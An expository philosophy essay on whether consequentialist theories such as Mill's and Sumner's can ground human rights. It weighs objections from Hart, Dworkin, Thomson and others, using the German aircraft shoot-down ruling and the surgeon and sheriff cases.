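# Can Consequentialism Ground Human Rights? Rights between Persons and Rights in Institutions

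## Human rights, consequentialism and the two levels

Human rights are claims that every person has simply by being human, such as the claim not to be tortured or to have a fair trial. Consequentialism is a family of moral theories on which whether conduct is right depends, directly or indirectly, only on how good the outcomes are. The best known is utilitarianism, on which the value of an outcome is the sum of everyone's well-being. Defenders of human rights usually want them to protect a person even when overriding them would do more good overall, so it is unclear whether a consequentialist can believe in human rights.

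A German law illustrates the conflict. Section 14(3) of the Aviation Security Act allowed the armed forces to shoot down an aircraft that someone meant to use as a weapon against people's lives. Suppose a hijacked plane carrying 150 people is heading for a stadium, where it will kill a thousand more. Shooting it down would kill the 150, but if the air force held back, they would die anyway, along with the thousand in the stadium. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Authorisation to shoot down aircraft in the Aviation Security Act void* (2006) reports that the judges declared the law void after four lawyers, a patent attorney and a flight captain challenged it.

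The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) struck down the provision partly because the constitution gave the federal parliament no power to pass it. The judges also found a breach of the right to life and of human dignity, reasoning that a state which kills passengers to save others treats them as "mere objects" of its rescue operation. They called the idea that people who board a plane consent to this "an entirely preposterous fiction". It made no difference that the passengers were doomed anyway, since a life has the same protection however little of it remains. Firing on a plane that carried only the attackers would not have violated their dignity, because they are responsible for what they set in motion.

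A consequentialist could agree with some of this. Organisations of pilots and cabin crew had told the court that a minister would have to decide within minutes, on suspicion, with poor information from the plane. If ministers would often order planes shot down by mistake, a law that lets them do so may kill more people than it saves. But the judges' answer about doomed passengers applies even when no one is mistaken, so a consequentialist would need a further argument to explain it.

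### What a human right is

The passengers had what philosophers, following the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918), call a claim-right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* gives the standard definition: A has a claim that B do something if and only if B has a duty *to A* to do it. An employee has a claim-right to her wages because her employer owes her a duty to pay them. An employer who withholds them wrongs her, and owes her an apology and compensation as well as the money. Rich people also have a duty to give to charity, but they owe it to nobody in particular, so a rich man who gives nothing may do wrong without wronging any given person. Some claim-rights hold against everyone, such as a child's right against abuse, which puts a duty on every other person.

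Hohfeld distinguished claims from immunities. A person has an immunity when someone else lacks the power to change her rights and duties. By the court's reasoning, the passengers had a claim that the state not kill them and an immunity against parliament, which could not make the killing lawful by passing a statute.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Rights* describes human rights as rights that come in lists, are universal and have high priority. Universality means that all living persons have them, whether or not their country's law or customs recognise them. There are some exceptions, such as that only adult citizens or residents can vote, and that a government may suspend freedom of movement during a riot or a wildfire. High priority means that human rights can compete with aims such as national security and prosperity, but not that they are absolute. The philosopher James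 Griffin describes them as "resistant to trade-offs, but not too resistant".

To explain how human rights can be independent of law, we need to distinguish moral rights from institutional rights. A moral right holds whether or not any law or custom recognises it, while an institutional right exists because an institution's rules, such as a constitution or a treaty, confer it. People who condemn slavery in a country that permits it are appealing to a moral right, since they have no institutional right to appeal to there.

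Cruft, Liao and Renzo (2015), in *The Philosophical Foundations of Human Rights*, contrast this picture with a "political" conception, which John Rawls, Charles Beitz and Joseph Raz have defended in different versions. The political conception defines human rights by their role in modern international politics, for instance in limiting what a state may do without outside interference. Raz asks whether Stone Age cave dwellers had a right to elementary, technical and higher education. Some theorists reply that human rights belong to everyone alive at a given time, but do not hold across all of history. Kahn (2020) rejects the claim-right model and instead sees human rights as matters of justice that societies should guarantee equally to everyone. The claim-right model is still harder for a consequentialist to satisfy, since it requires a duty that somebody owes to each holder.

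### Consequentialism, and how people should decide

Act-consequentialism is the view that an act is right if and only if no available alternative has better consequences. Eggleston (2014), in *Act utilitarianism*, describes an agent who can do any of seven things, each leading to a different world. The worlds are ranked by the well-being they contain, and the right act is the one that leads to the top world. If several worlds tie for the top, any of the corresponding acts is right. Whether an act is criminal, disloyal or selfish matters only through its effects.

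Consequentialists need not rank outcomes by total well-being. In *Consequentialism*, Vallentyne (2006) compares an action that gives John 99 units of well-being and Jane and Mary none with an action that gives all three 33 each. A utilitarian has to judge the two outcomes equally good. Many consequentialists prefer the equal distribution, and this is consistent because consequentialism itself does not specify what makes an outcome good.

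Rule-consequentialists hold that an act is right if and only if it is allowed by the rules whose general acceptance would have the best consequences. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Act and Rule Utilitarianism* explains how this approach differs from act utilitarianism through John Wilkes Booth's assassination of Abraham Lincoln. An act utilitarian looks at the effects of that one killing, while a rule utilitarian looks at the effects of killing as a type of action.

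None of these definitions is a method for making decisions. Critics often object that nobody can work out all the consequences of every act, and consequentialists reply by distinguishing a criterion of rightness from a decision procedure. A criterion of rightness is the standard that determines whether an act is right, whether or not anyone consults it. A decision procedure is the way an agent should go about choosing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* compares this to investing. Total return is what makes an investment good, but an investor who accepts that standard may still choose best by buying an index fund and no longer trying to pick winners.

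Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, argued that objections to act-utilitarianism based on its practical difficulties fail because they blur this distinction. The distinction also means that an act can be permissible because of good consequences the agent never considered. In Vallentyne's example, a thief steals a yacht purely to get rich. If the yacht belonged to terrorists who were about to use it to kill thousands, the theft may have had the best consequences and so have been permissible.

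An act-consequentialist can say that people should respect one another's rights without calculating the consequences, because people who calculate make mistakes and favour themselves. In Eggleston's version, which goes further than rules of thumb, the ideal agent cares about honesty and promises for their own sake, and feels guilty at the thought of setting them aside even when she is convinced that doing so would do more good. But the criterion of rightness is unchanged. If violating a right has the best outcome, the violation is still the right act, and critics say that this verdict is what counts. Hooker, in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, sees a problem in prescribing a decision procedure full of rules while giving rules no part in the criterion. The distinction between decision procedure and criterion therefore explains why a consequentialist would want people to treat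 one another *as if* they had rights, but it leaves open whether they have them.

### Two meanings of "level"

Discussions of rights and consequences often refer to a personal and an institutional "level", but the word is used for two different contrasts. One is whether another person or an institution, such as a state, owes the duty. The other is whether the consequentialist principle evaluates single acts or public rules. Either kind of principle can be applied to the duties of persons or of institutions.

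| | The principle evaluates a single act | The principle evaluates a public rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Another person owes the duty** | A man considers reading his neighbour's letters to find out who stole a bicycle | A community considers whether to keep its shared rule against reading other people's letters |
| **An institution owes the duty** | A minister considers ordering the air force to shoot down one particular plane | A parliament considers whether any minister should have that power |

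When comparing the top left of this table with the bottom right, it is easy to mistake a difference between acts and rules for a difference between persons and states. A minister facing one hijacked plane is an official, but her problem has much in common with the private person's, because she has one act to choose and a great deal depends on it. Parliament's problem is different, because it must consider every minister who will ever hold the power and every plane that anyone will ever suspect.

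The German judges kept these questions apart. They ruled that the legislature may not authorise such killings, but expressly left open how the criminal law should treat someone who gave the order anyway. This shows that a ruling on the law need not settle how to judge someone who breaks it, though the judges did not say that the order could be right.

Here, the personal level is where one individual must decide how to treat another, and the institutional level is where people design and maintain public rules, offices and powers. Some consequentialists base their whole theory on this distinction. In *Consequentialism and Its Demands*, Tanyi and Miklos (2024) defend an "institutional consequentialism" that places the consequentialist burden on institutions and requires individuals mainly to set them up and maintain them.

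### Who can violate a human right?

A dispute about the concept of human rights also affects how much a consequentialist has to show. On the interactional reading, every human agent, private or official, has a direct responsibility not to violate human rights. On the institutional reading, human rights are claims on states or other coercive institutions, and only those who act for these institutions can violate human rights. Alì (2016), in *Institutional Interpretation of Human Rights*, places Simon Caney, Thomas Nagel, John Tasioulas and Griffin close to the interactional side, and Beitz, James Nickel, Mathias Risse and Thomas Pogge on the institutional side.

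Pogge has done most to work out the institutional reading. Pogge (1992), in *Cosmopolitanism and sovereignty*, held that social institutions, not the conduct of governments, directly fulfil or violate human rights. In later work, which Alì examines, he allows that human rights can be violated by governments and their officials, and probably by guerrilla leaders and the heads of large corporations, but "not by a petty criminal or by a violent husband". According to Pogge (2000), in *The international significance of human rights*, any coercive order must give the people who live under it secure access to the things they have human rights to. A low number of violations does not prove that access is secure, because frightened people may censor themselves and give the police nothing to punish.

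Alì cites two killings to illustrate Pogge's account. In Iraq, a father beat his adolescent daughter to death over her affection for a British soldier. Nobody charged him, and the local authorities appear to have supported him. In Canada, a father beat his adolescent daughter to death for refusing to wear the hijab, and prosecutors charged him with first-degree murder. On Pogge's account, human rights were infringed in Iraq but not in Canada, because Canadian institutions generally protect people from such violence.

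Many readers will find it hard to accept that the Canadian father did not violate human rights, and Alì criticizes this verdict. He thinks Pogge never adequately explains why a person's human rights should give her claims against institutions but not against a man who attacks her. He suspects that Pogge mistakes one function of human rights, setting the limits of legitimate state power, for their whole nature. Pogge can reply that the father committed a crime and a terrible moral wrong, and that only the label "human rights violation" is mistaken.

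That answer limits how much the dispute can help a consequentialist. If the institutional reading is correct, a theory that justifies only constitutions, courts and treaties might justify all the *human* rights there are. But the Canadian girl still had a moral right that her father not kill her, whether or not we call it a human right, and a theory of how persons may treat one another has to account for it. Even on Pogge's terms, then, a consequentialist who succeeds only with institutions still has to explain rights like hers.

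### What a successful grounding must deliver

To tell whether a consequentialist has grounded human rights or only something that resembles them, one needs tests.

A right must have enough weight to hold out against ordinary gains, even when breaching it would do slightly more good, but it need not hold out against everything. Nagel, who defends a non-consequentialist view of rights, allows that some evils are great enough to justify murdering or torturing an innocent person to prevent them. The worry about consequentialism is therefore that its rights give way for too small a gain, not that they give way in a catastrophe.

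A right is owed to its holder, so if the state violates the passengers' rights by shooting down the plane, it wrongs the passengers. If the only thing wrong with shooting, on a given theory, is that the world contains less well-being than it might have, the theory provides a reason not to shoot but does not yet account for a right.

Human rights belong to everyone, so their justification has to cover people whose protection is expensive or unpopular, and people nobody would miss. Showing that the rights do good on average is not enough. Non-consequentialist theories can struggle with this requirement too. Griffin's own theory bases human rights on the capacity to choose and pursue a conception of a worthwhile life, which leaves infants without them.

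The most contested test is whether a right holds for the right reason. Status theorists believe that people have rights because of what they are. Warren Quinn, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says that respect for rights is good because people actually have them, and that consequentialists get this backwards. Instrumental theorists justify rights as means to a good outcome or a good distribution of benefits. If the test required a status theory, consequentialists would fail by definition, and the test would be worthless. Under a fairer version, the justification must be about the person the right protects, rather than treating her protection as a by-product of benefits to others. Even this may be too strict for some rights. Raz thinks a journalist's right to protect his sources rests more on the public's interest in independent media than on the journalist's own interest,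 and few would conclude that journalists lack the right. It is much harder to claim that a right against torture rests mainly on other people's interests.

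## How a right can be derived from good consequences

Jeremy Bentham (1748–1832), the founder of utilitarianism, believed that good consequences could justify legal rights and that no other rights existed. In *Critique of the Doctrine of Inalienable, Natural Rights*, an extract from his *Anarchical Fallacies*, he attacked the French revolutionaries' 1789 declaration that every political association exists to preserve people's natural and imprescriptible rights. He took "natural" to mean that people had these rights before there was any government, and "imprescriptible" to mean that no government could abolish them. He called natural rights "simple nonsense", and natural and imprescriptible rights "nonsense upon stilts".

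Bentham argued that rights depend on laws, and laws on government. People without rights are worse off, so they have a reason to want them, but a reason to want a right is not the right itself, just as "hunger is not bread". Schofield (2003), in *Jeremy Bentham's 'Nonsense upon Stilts'*, adds that Bentham thought claims about natural rights reflected only the desires of the people who made them, and gave the revolutionaries' violent passions a respectable appearance.

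Bentham held that society should keep a right for as long as the right benefits it on the whole, and abolish the right once abolition would be better. Applying this test requires specifying the right, the time and the circumstances. The test works for rights that a legal system already contains or might adopt. But Bentham cannot use it to say that a slave *has* a right to freedom where the law denies it, only that there is good reason to give her one.

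### Mill's definition and the five steps

John Stuart Mill, a utilitarian of the next generation, closed this gap by defining a right differently. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), he wrote that to have a right is "to have something which society ought to defend me in the possession of". Society can defend a person through the law, or through education and public opinion. If someone asks why it ought to, Mill can give "no other reason than general utility". On this definition, the slave has a right to her freedom if society has a good enough reason to protect it.

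We can build a five-step derivation from Mill's chapter and illustrate it with the right not to be imprisoned arbitrarily, one of the protections that English barons won from King John in Magna Carta in 1215.

1. **An interest.** People need to be able to go about their lives without someone locking them up.
2. **A standing threat.** Rulers and their officers have the power to lock people up, and often have a motive.
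3. **A rule that protects the interest.** Nobody may imprison anyone without due legal process.
4. **A gain from general compliance.** If officials generally follow the rule, everyone can make plans and criticise the ruler without fear. This is worth more than what society loses when a court releases someone dangerous.
5. **The right.** Society therefore ought to defend each person's freedom from arbitrary imprisonment, which is what it means for each person to have a right to it.

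For Mill, the most important interest is security. People differ in most of what they need, but everyone needs security, because nothing beyond the present moment would be worth having if anyone stronger could take it away. Security depends on general compliance with the rules against harming one another, since a few law-abiding neighbours do not make anyone safe. If people did not normally obey these rules, Mill thinks, everyone would have to treat everyone else as a probable enemy. He also argues that security is so vital, and people resent those who threaten it so strongly, that the difference in degree between rights and other benefits comes to feel like a difference in kind.

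Mill does not count everything useful as a right. A professional who earns £300 a year has a right to compete fairly for his income, but no right to the £300, because society has not undertaken to provide it. Someone who owns £10,000 of government stock at three per cent has a right to £300 a year, because society has undertaken to pay it. Nobody has a right to charity, however useful it is, because violating a right always wrongs some "assignable person", and charity is not owed to anyone in particular.

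Allan (2023), in *Can Utilitarianism Ground Human Rights?*, supports the derivation with history, arguing that human rights declarations from Magna Carta to the United Nations declaration of 1948 arose when whole classes of people were suffering, and that they set out the minimum conditions for avoiding misery and living a satisfying life. This history is good evidence of what prompted people to write the declarations but weaker evidence of what justifies the rights in them, since the American drafters of 1776 believed that a Creator had endowed people with their rights. Allan considers that belief superfluous, but he needs the moral argument to show that it is.

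A critic could accept the first four steps and still reject the fifth, because it relies on Mill's definition of a right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this is not what people ordinarily mean by the word. Many believers have held that God has a right to command human beings, without meaning that society ought to defend God's possession of that power. Mill's definition would also make it senseless to claim a right *not* to be protected by society, yet the claim seems coherent. The entry therefore reads Mill as stipulating a meaning that fits his theory. He is entitled to do so, but a consequentialist who follows him then has to show that rights in this sense do what we expect human rights to do.

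### Sumner's more exact version

L. W. Sumner defended Bentham's rejection of natural rights in "Rights Denaturalized", a chapter in *Utility and Rights*, edited by Frey (1984). He worried that people were claiming too many rights, such as the right of embryos not to be frozen and the right of everyone to have been conceived by sexual means. He argued that to distinguish genuine rights from bogus ones, we need a moral theory that can determine who holds a right, what it is a right to, and how strong it is against competing considerations.

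Suppose a country gives the vote to everyone over eighteen. Being over eighteen gives someone a vote only if there is a valid rule that gives adults the vote, within a system of rules that people generally accept and follow. These background conditions explain why officials have a duty to let an adult vote. A natural-rights theorist can name the property that supposedly gives people their rights, such as being human, but on Sumner's view has no equivalent of the rule and the practices that sustain it.

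Human nature does not settle the details of our rights either. Our capacity for choice may suggest a right to be free, and our need for food may suggest a right to the necessities of life, but nothing in our nature determines which right should prevail when the two conflict. If rights derive from utility, we at least have a standard outside the rights themselves for resolving the conflict.

Sumner's discussion of the right to life shows that it can matter a great deal which interest a right protects. If the right protects a person's interest in staying alive, she cannot release others from their duty not to kill her, and she has a duty to preserve her own life. If it protects her interest in controlling whether she lives, she can release them. The interest that a consequentialist starts from may therefore determine whether helping someone to die violates her rights.

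In his book *The Moral Foundation of Rights* (1987), Sumner analysed moral rights as morally justified conventional rights, and he used a consequentialist theory to supply the justification. A conventional right is one conferred by the rules of a legal system or of a society's shared morality. On this account, saying that we have a moral right to worship freely means that a policy of conferring that conventional right on us is morally justified. Unlike Bentham, Sumner can therefore say that a slave has a moral right to freedom, because a policy of freeing her is justified even if her society has not adopted it. His account is also more precise than Mill's, because it applies the justification to a policy of conferring a specific set of claims, liberties, powers and immunities.

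*Consequentialist Rights* (1989), a critical notice of Sumner's book, gives a counterexample in which an evil genius threatens to kill the whole population if we bring into force any system of rules that includes a right to worship freely. It would then arguably be best not to confer the right, so on Sumner's account we would have no moral right to worship freely. But we could consistently think that we still had the right and that the evil genius was forcing us to leave it unprotected. A consequentialist might reply that only ordinary circumstances count in deciding which rights people have. That avoids the result, but it is hard to explain on consequentialist grounds why we should ignore such a large consequence.

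### Rights because of what people are

Status theorists have no difficulty with the evil genius, because on their view his threat cannot change the facts that give people rights. Warren Quinn thinks that a person is constituted by his body and mind, so it is fitting for him to have the main say over what others may do to them. An arrangement that denied him that say would be "a grave indignity", whatever it did for overall welfare. Robert Nozick, whose *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) revived this kind of theory, described rights as side constraints, which limit what people may do in pursuit of any goal, even the goal of having fewer violations of the same constraint. Frances Kamm suggests that recognising everyone's right to speak is perhaps "the only appropriate way to treat people with minds of their own".

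An instrumental theorist has to work backward from a desirable outcome to the rights that would bring it about. Most people will find the status explanation of why torture is wrong more natural than an instrumental one, because it is about the victim and needs no premise about what would happen if torture were common.

It is harder to explain why the facts about a person have this moral significance. Bentham complained that defenders of natural rights offered "so much flat assertion". Thomas Nagel, who accepts a status theory, admits that it has proved extremely difficult to make the special value of each individual intelligible. A consequentialist can at least explain why interests matter, since almost everyone agrees that suffering and living in fear are bad for people.

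### Why freedom of expression has the shape it has

Kamm's argument explains why everyone should be free to speak. But the right that most people believe in is more complicated, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy casts doubt on whether status theorists can explain it. The right covers damning personal attacks, but gives speakers more freedom to attack public figures than private citizens. It sometimes covers statements the speaker knows are false, which people tend to tolerate more in political campaigns than in advertising or in court.

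An instrumental theorist can repeat the derivation for each kind of speech. The public needs to know when powerful people misuse their positions. If any mistake about a minister could ruin a reporter, she would hold back true accusations along with false ones. The minister can also easily reply in public. The public usually learns little it needs to know from accusations against a shopkeeper, who may lose his livelihood and has no comparable audience for a reply.

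Similar reasoning can explain how the law treats lies. Buyers cannot test a medicine before they take it, and a regulator can check the seller's claims without caring much which company succeeds. A false statement in court can send an innocent person to prison. But officials who could punish false campaign claims would be judging speech that might remove their own government from power, and rival candidates already have a strong motive to expose a lie.

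Status theorists can reply that politicians accept scrutiny when they seek office, and that private citizens have a right to their good names. This explains much of the difference in how public figures and private citizens are treated, though not the treatment of people who become famous against their will. It does less to explain why lies told for votes are treated differently from lies told for money. Both manipulate the listener, so if what matters is respect for people with minds of their own, they seem equally bad.

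A status theorist could also hold that people have a right to speak because of what they are, and that consequences determine only the right's boundaries. The example is therefore a good argument against the view that status explains the whole right, but it does not show that consequences explain why we have the right.

### Are the facts too loose?

The flexibility that helps with free expression also leads to the objection that instrumental theorists begin with the rights they already favour and then tell a "just so" story about the consequences that would justify them. Predictions about what would happen under different rules are usually uncertain enough to allow this. For example, a consequentialist who wanted to punish campaign lies more severely than false advertisements could point out that a misleading shampoo advertisement costs each buyer a few pounds, while a lie in a campaign can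 put the wrong government in power for years. This argument is about as plausible as the one for treating campaign lies more leniently.

R. G. Frey explained why the problem is difficult to avoid in his criticism of R. M. Hare, who defended a two-level theory on which we use consequences to select general principles, and then usually follow them without calculating. Frey asked how we could know which principle to select, for example "Keep promises" or "Keep important promises". The first may lead people to keep trivial promises even when the consequences are very bad, while the second lets people judge importance for themselves, so they may break promises that they should keep. To decide which is better, we would have to estimate the effects of each on everyone, in every kind of situation where people make promises, and Frey thought that such estimates could easily turn into guesses. More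 specific principles would not help much, because there would soon be too many for anyone to learn.

Frey accepted that having some rule about promises is obviously better than having none. This suggests that the looseness affects some parts of the derivation more than others. We can know without a precise calculation that people are better off where officials cannot imprison them at will, since the interest is large, almost everyone shares it, and the threat is familiar. It is much less clear exactly how long the police should be able to hold a suspect before charging him. A consequentialist can be confident about the core of such rights while admitting that their details depend on evidence we may not have. But she then has to be equally modest about the details of free expression.

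Hapla (2024), in *Lidská práva jako utilitaristický projekt* ("Human Rights as a Utilitarian Project"), offers a different reply. He argues that utilitarians should compare existing practices with the available alternatives and change them when an alternative turns out to be better, but he does not expect them to show that existing practices maximise well-being. He illustrates this with a doctor who could kill one healthy man in a waiting room and use his organs to save five patients. Utilitarians have a reason to oppose the killing, even though it may seem that they should approve, because people respond to incentives and patients would no longer trust hospitals if doctors did this. Hapla thinks that critics who use such cases usually overlook facts of this kind. He suggests that rights are the best means of promoting human well-being because people are vulnerable, make plans for their lives,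 and have limited knowledge and altruism.

This makes the calculation more manageable, but it does not fully answer the charge of telling "just so" stories. Hapla assumes that institutional human rights are correct and then looks for utilitarian reasons that explain why, which is close to what the critics describe. He also calls the link between human nature and rights a hypothesis that needs further study. Its truth depends partly on what happens to societies that protect rights and to those that do not.

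Instrumental theorists can also point out that their opponents have a similar problem. If Sumner is right that human nature supports too many conflicting rights, natural-rights theorists can choose the aspects of it that suit the rights they favour. Mill made the same complaint about justice. Some people think it just for a more talented worker to earn more, because he contributes more to the joint product, and others think it unjust, because he did nothing to deserve his talent. Mill thought that only social utility could decide between them. Disagreements about utility can be just as stubborn, but we at least know what evidence would help to resolve them.

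### Are rights redundant?

Frey thought that if rights are derived entirely from utility, we could leave them out and discuss utility directly. He accepted legal and other institutional rights, but doubted that there were any moral rights beyond them, and argued that such rights would be superfluous even if they existed. If we had a complete theory of right and wrong, he argued, we would already know how to act, and arguments about who has which rights distract us from working out that theory.

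Frey presented act-utilitarians who want to keep moral rights with a dilemma. If rights help determine which acts are right, then consequences are not the only thing that does, and the theory is no longer act-utilitarian. If rights play no part in determining which acts are right, they are mere "appendage rights". According to Frey, this objection applies however strong the rights are. Even if people should never violate a right in practice, because they are too biased or ignorant to identify the exceptions, violations are still wrong because of their consequences.

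Hapla agrees that something is redundant, but he thinks it is the moral human rights that other theorists place behind the law. Philosophers usually try to justify these rights by something further, such as basic needs or the capacity to choose a way of life, so we might derive institutional rights directly from that justification. Moral rights are also a poor guide to what the law should contain. A child may have a moral right to equal treatment within her family, but it would be absurd to make this a legal right. Many legal catalogues include the right to have one's case heard by the judge whom the law assigns, though it is hard to find a corresponding moral right. A utilitarian can explain both cases by asking which rights would be useful as law.

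A concept can be useful even if we can explain it in other terms. On Mill's account, a woman's right not to be beaten means not only that beating her does harm, but also that society ought to protect her in particular and that anyone who beats her wrongs her. Stealing a bicycle may do less harm than giving nothing to charity, but only the thief takes something that society ought to secure for a particular person. A utilitarian who stopped talking about rights would still need some way to mark this difference.

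Sumner, as quoted in *Consequentialist Rights*, accepts one part of the redundancy charge. If having a moral right to worship freely consists in the policy of conferring the conventional right being justified, then we cannot give the moral right as the reason for conferring it, because the conclusion would be a reason for itself. Many campaigners do give moral rights as reasons, for instance when they say that the state should abolish slavery *because* slaves have a right to be free. Sumner would have to replace their reason with the consequences that make abolition the better policy, such as an end to the slaves' suffering and fear.

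Frey's dilemma is less of a problem for rule-consequentialists, who hold that an act can be wrong because it breaks a justified rule, and that such a rule can give someone a right. Act-consequentialists can say that the rule is useful and that society ought to enforce it, but on their theory breaking the rule is never what makes an act wrong.

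## The objection that derived rights are too weak

Many critics think that an act-consequentialist cannot believe in rights at all. We can set out their argument as follows.

1. If a person has a right that others not do something to her, then doing it is sometimes wrong even though it would have the best outcome.
2. If act-consequentialism is true, then doing what has the best outcome is never wrong.
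3. Therefore, if act-consequentialism is true, nobody has any rights.

Premise 2 follows from the definition of act-consequentialism, so the dispute is about premise 1, which critics support with examples.

### The surgeon and the sheriff

Hapla discusses the example of a doctor who could kill a healthy man and use his organs to save five patients. In Thomson's version, in *The Realm of Rights* (1990), a surgeon first asks the man, who is young, whether he would like to volunteer. He answers, "I deeply sympathize, but no." Thomson thinks the surgeon obviously may not cut him up anyway. She treats this as a datum and thinks any moral theory that permits the killing needs revision.

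In another standard example, people in a town blame a minority for a murder. The sheriff cannot find the murderer, and he knows that a mob will kill dozens of the minority's members unless a court convicts someone soon. He could prevent the killings by fabricating evidence against an innocent man, whom the state would then hang. In this case an official would commit the wrong, and the victim would lose a fair trial as well as his life.

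If nothing matters except the number of deaths, an act-consequentialist must conclude that the surgeon and the sheriff should both go ahead. Most people think this would violate the victims' rights and therefore be wrong. If they are correct, premise 1 is true.

### The separateness of persons

Rawls traced such verdicts to a basic mistake, writing in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that "Utilitarianism does not take seriously the distinction between persons". The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained this charge in *Between Utility and Rights* (1979).

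A prudent person puts up with a painful visit to the dentist to avoid worse pain later. This is reasonable because the same person bears the pain and gets the benefit. Utilitarians reason about a whole society as if it were one person. But when the surgeon kills the young man, other people get the benefit, and because a society is not a person, nobody experiences the larger total of happiness.

Hart adds that utilitarians value people only as the places where pleasure or satisfaction occurs. They count a Brahmin's pain and an Untouchable's equally, which sounds egalitarian, but they care about the distribution of happiness only when it affects the total.

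Other consequentialists do care about distribution for its own sake, but this does not help the young man. Someone who especially wants to prevent people from ending up very badly off will still think that one early death is better than five.

Nozick objected to sacrificing one person for others because "his is the only life he has", but each of the five patients also has only one life. The separateness of persons explains why the patients' gain does not compensate the young man, but not why the surgeon must let five people die. That requires the further claim that killing someone to benefit others is worse than failing to save those others.

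Hart called the charge against utilitarianism "profound and penetrating", but he thought that Nozick drew far too much from it. Nozick held that people have a few very strict rights, mainly against violence, theft, fraud and breach of contract, and that the state may tax them only to protect these rights. He called taxing earnings to relieve poverty "on a par with" forced labour. Hart replied that a taxpayer can still choose whether to work and what work to do, and that losing some income is nothing like losing a vital organ. We can believe that relieving one person's great suffering justifies a small loss to another without imagining that they are parts of a single being.

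Hart also asked why respect for separate persons should support only rights against interference. Most people cannot shape their own lives without education and some resources, so the same respect might support rights to those too. Under Nozick's theory, nobody has a human right to basic education or relief from poverty. A theory can therefore be very strict about a few rights and still leave out much of what people mean by human rights.

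### Rights as trumps

The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin described rights as "trumps", like the playing cards that beat every other suit. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), he distinguished rights from collective goals. A government that wants to increase munitions manufacture has a goal, and no particular manufacturer is entitled to a contract. Officials pursuing a goal may give one person less whenever this produces a greater benefit overall. A right is a particular person's claim to some liberty, opportunity or resource, and it counts in favour of protecting her even when this serves no other aim and sets some back. On this definition, a person has no right to a liberty that is protected only while this serves the general welfare.

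Thomson thinks the metaphor of rights as trumps exaggerates their strength. A man has a right that others not kick him in the shin, but kicking him would be permissible if it saved four lives. Rights are at most "more or less high cards". On her account, a right is stronger the worse its infringement would be for its holder, and infringing a stronger right requires a greater benefit to others to justify it.

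Hart also examines at length Dworkin's unusual explanation of why people have rights against the general welfare. A woman who wants to worship at her temple has what Dworkin called a personal preference, because it concerns what she gets. Neighbours who want the state to close the temple because they despise her religion have an external preference, because it concerns what someone else gets. Dworkin thought that a utilitarian calculation or a majority vote that includes external preferences fails to treat people with equal concern and respect. Nobody can reliably separate the two kinds of preference in practice, so people need rights to the liberties that external preferences are likely to threaten.

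Hart objected that if this were the reason for rights, people would have fewer of them as their neighbours became more tolerant. The argument would also give no one rights against a tyrant who ignored both majorities and the general welfare. Hart also denied that counting external preferences is unfair. When England relaxed its law against homosexuality in 1967, the preferences of heterosexuals who wanted other people to have this freedom may well have decided the outcome, yet the losing side could hardly complain that they had not been treated as equals.

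Hart thought that banning a religion is bad because of what it does to believers' lives. A tyrant who banned every religion would treat all believers alike and do even more harm. To defend freedom of worship, we have to say that it matters more than any gain in general welfare from restricting it. Some liberties, he wrote, are "too precious to be put at the mercy of numbers". Mill would agree that some interests matter far more than others, but he would still justify protecting them by general utility. Hart wanted a different foundation and admitted that nobody had found a satisfactory one. His essay supports the objection to utilitarianism but also undermines two of the best-known alternatives.

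### Would the killing really be for the best?

Consequentialists can reply, as Hapla does, that the surgeon would not bring about the best outcome, because patients would lose their trust in hospitals. MacAskill, Meissner and Chappell (2023), in *The Rights Objection*, add that many people could then die of undiagnosed or untreated illnesses. The surgeon might expect to keep the killing secret, but he could not be sure. Suppose a scandal would cost a thousand lives. Killing the young man saves four lives on balance, so its expected result is bad unless the chance of discovery is below 0.4 per cent. He should also remember that most people who conclude that a murder would be for the best are mistaken.

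The sheriff's plan has further risks. The real murderer would remain free, and the mob would learn that threatening a riot works. The philosopher Philippa Foot, whom Gewirth (1981) quotes in *Are There Any Absolute Rights?*, similarly argued that if we gave in to threats, anyone who wanted us to do something wrong would only have to threaten to do something worse.

Thomson considers a version of this reply that relies on the chance that the transplants will fail. She answers that even a surgeon so skilled that the transplants would almost certainly succeed would have to leave the young man alone. It is hard to believe that killing the young man becomes more acceptable as the surgeon's technique improves, or that a surgeon who is good at hiding his crimes has less reason not to commit them.

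The reply gives consequentialists good grounds for telling real surgeons and sheriffs not to do such things. But premise 1 is about what would be wrong if the act *did* have the best outcome, so showing that this rarely happens does not help. MacAskill and colleagues suggest that a utilitarian can accept that the surgeon should kill in a case where killing really would be best.

### Can we trust our reaction?

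Utilitarians can instead question whether our reaction to the case is reliable. MacAskill and colleagues suggest that people have rightly absorbed a strict norm against murder because they are bad at recognising exceptions to it. If so, they will recoil from the surgeon's act even in the very rare case where following the norm leads to a worse result. Some psychologists also think that our ancestors, who lived in small groups, evolved a quick emotional resistance to harming people directly, which still influences us when slower calculation would serve us better.

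In an essay for the London Review of Books (2021), Thomas Nagel describes a real case that provokes this kind of resistance. During the Second World War, the French Resistance captured a collaborator and let the philosopher Stuart Hampshire, then in British military intelligence, question him before they shot him. The man would talk only if Hampshire guaranteed to hand him over to the British. Hampshire could not guarantee this and would not pretend otherwise, so the man told him nothing. A false promise might have produced useful information. But Nagel thinks even people who believe Hampshire should have lied can feel what stopped him.

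Nagel argues that we cannot dismiss such a reaction merely because it is quick and emotional. If murder and betrayal are wrong in themselves, we should expect people to recoil from them. Utilitarians also rely on an intuition, that it is better to save more lives than fewer. Nagel agrees with the philosopher Selim Berker that disagreement about how to respond to the psychological findings is itself a moral disagreement. Nagel concludes that neither side has refuted the other.

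The explanations should nevertheless make us less confident about the surgeon case. If people who had absorbed a useful norm would recoil from the killing whether or not it was wrong, their reaction is weaker evidence than Thomson supposes. That would reduce the support for premise 1, but it would not be evidence that the premise is false.

### The claims of the five

The five patients would each lose as much by dying as the young man would. MacAskill and colleagues suspect that status quo bias makes us overlook this, since it is only luck that he has healthy organs and they do not. If none of the six knew which of them was healthy, they would all agree to the killing, because it would raise each person's chance of survival from one in six to five in six.

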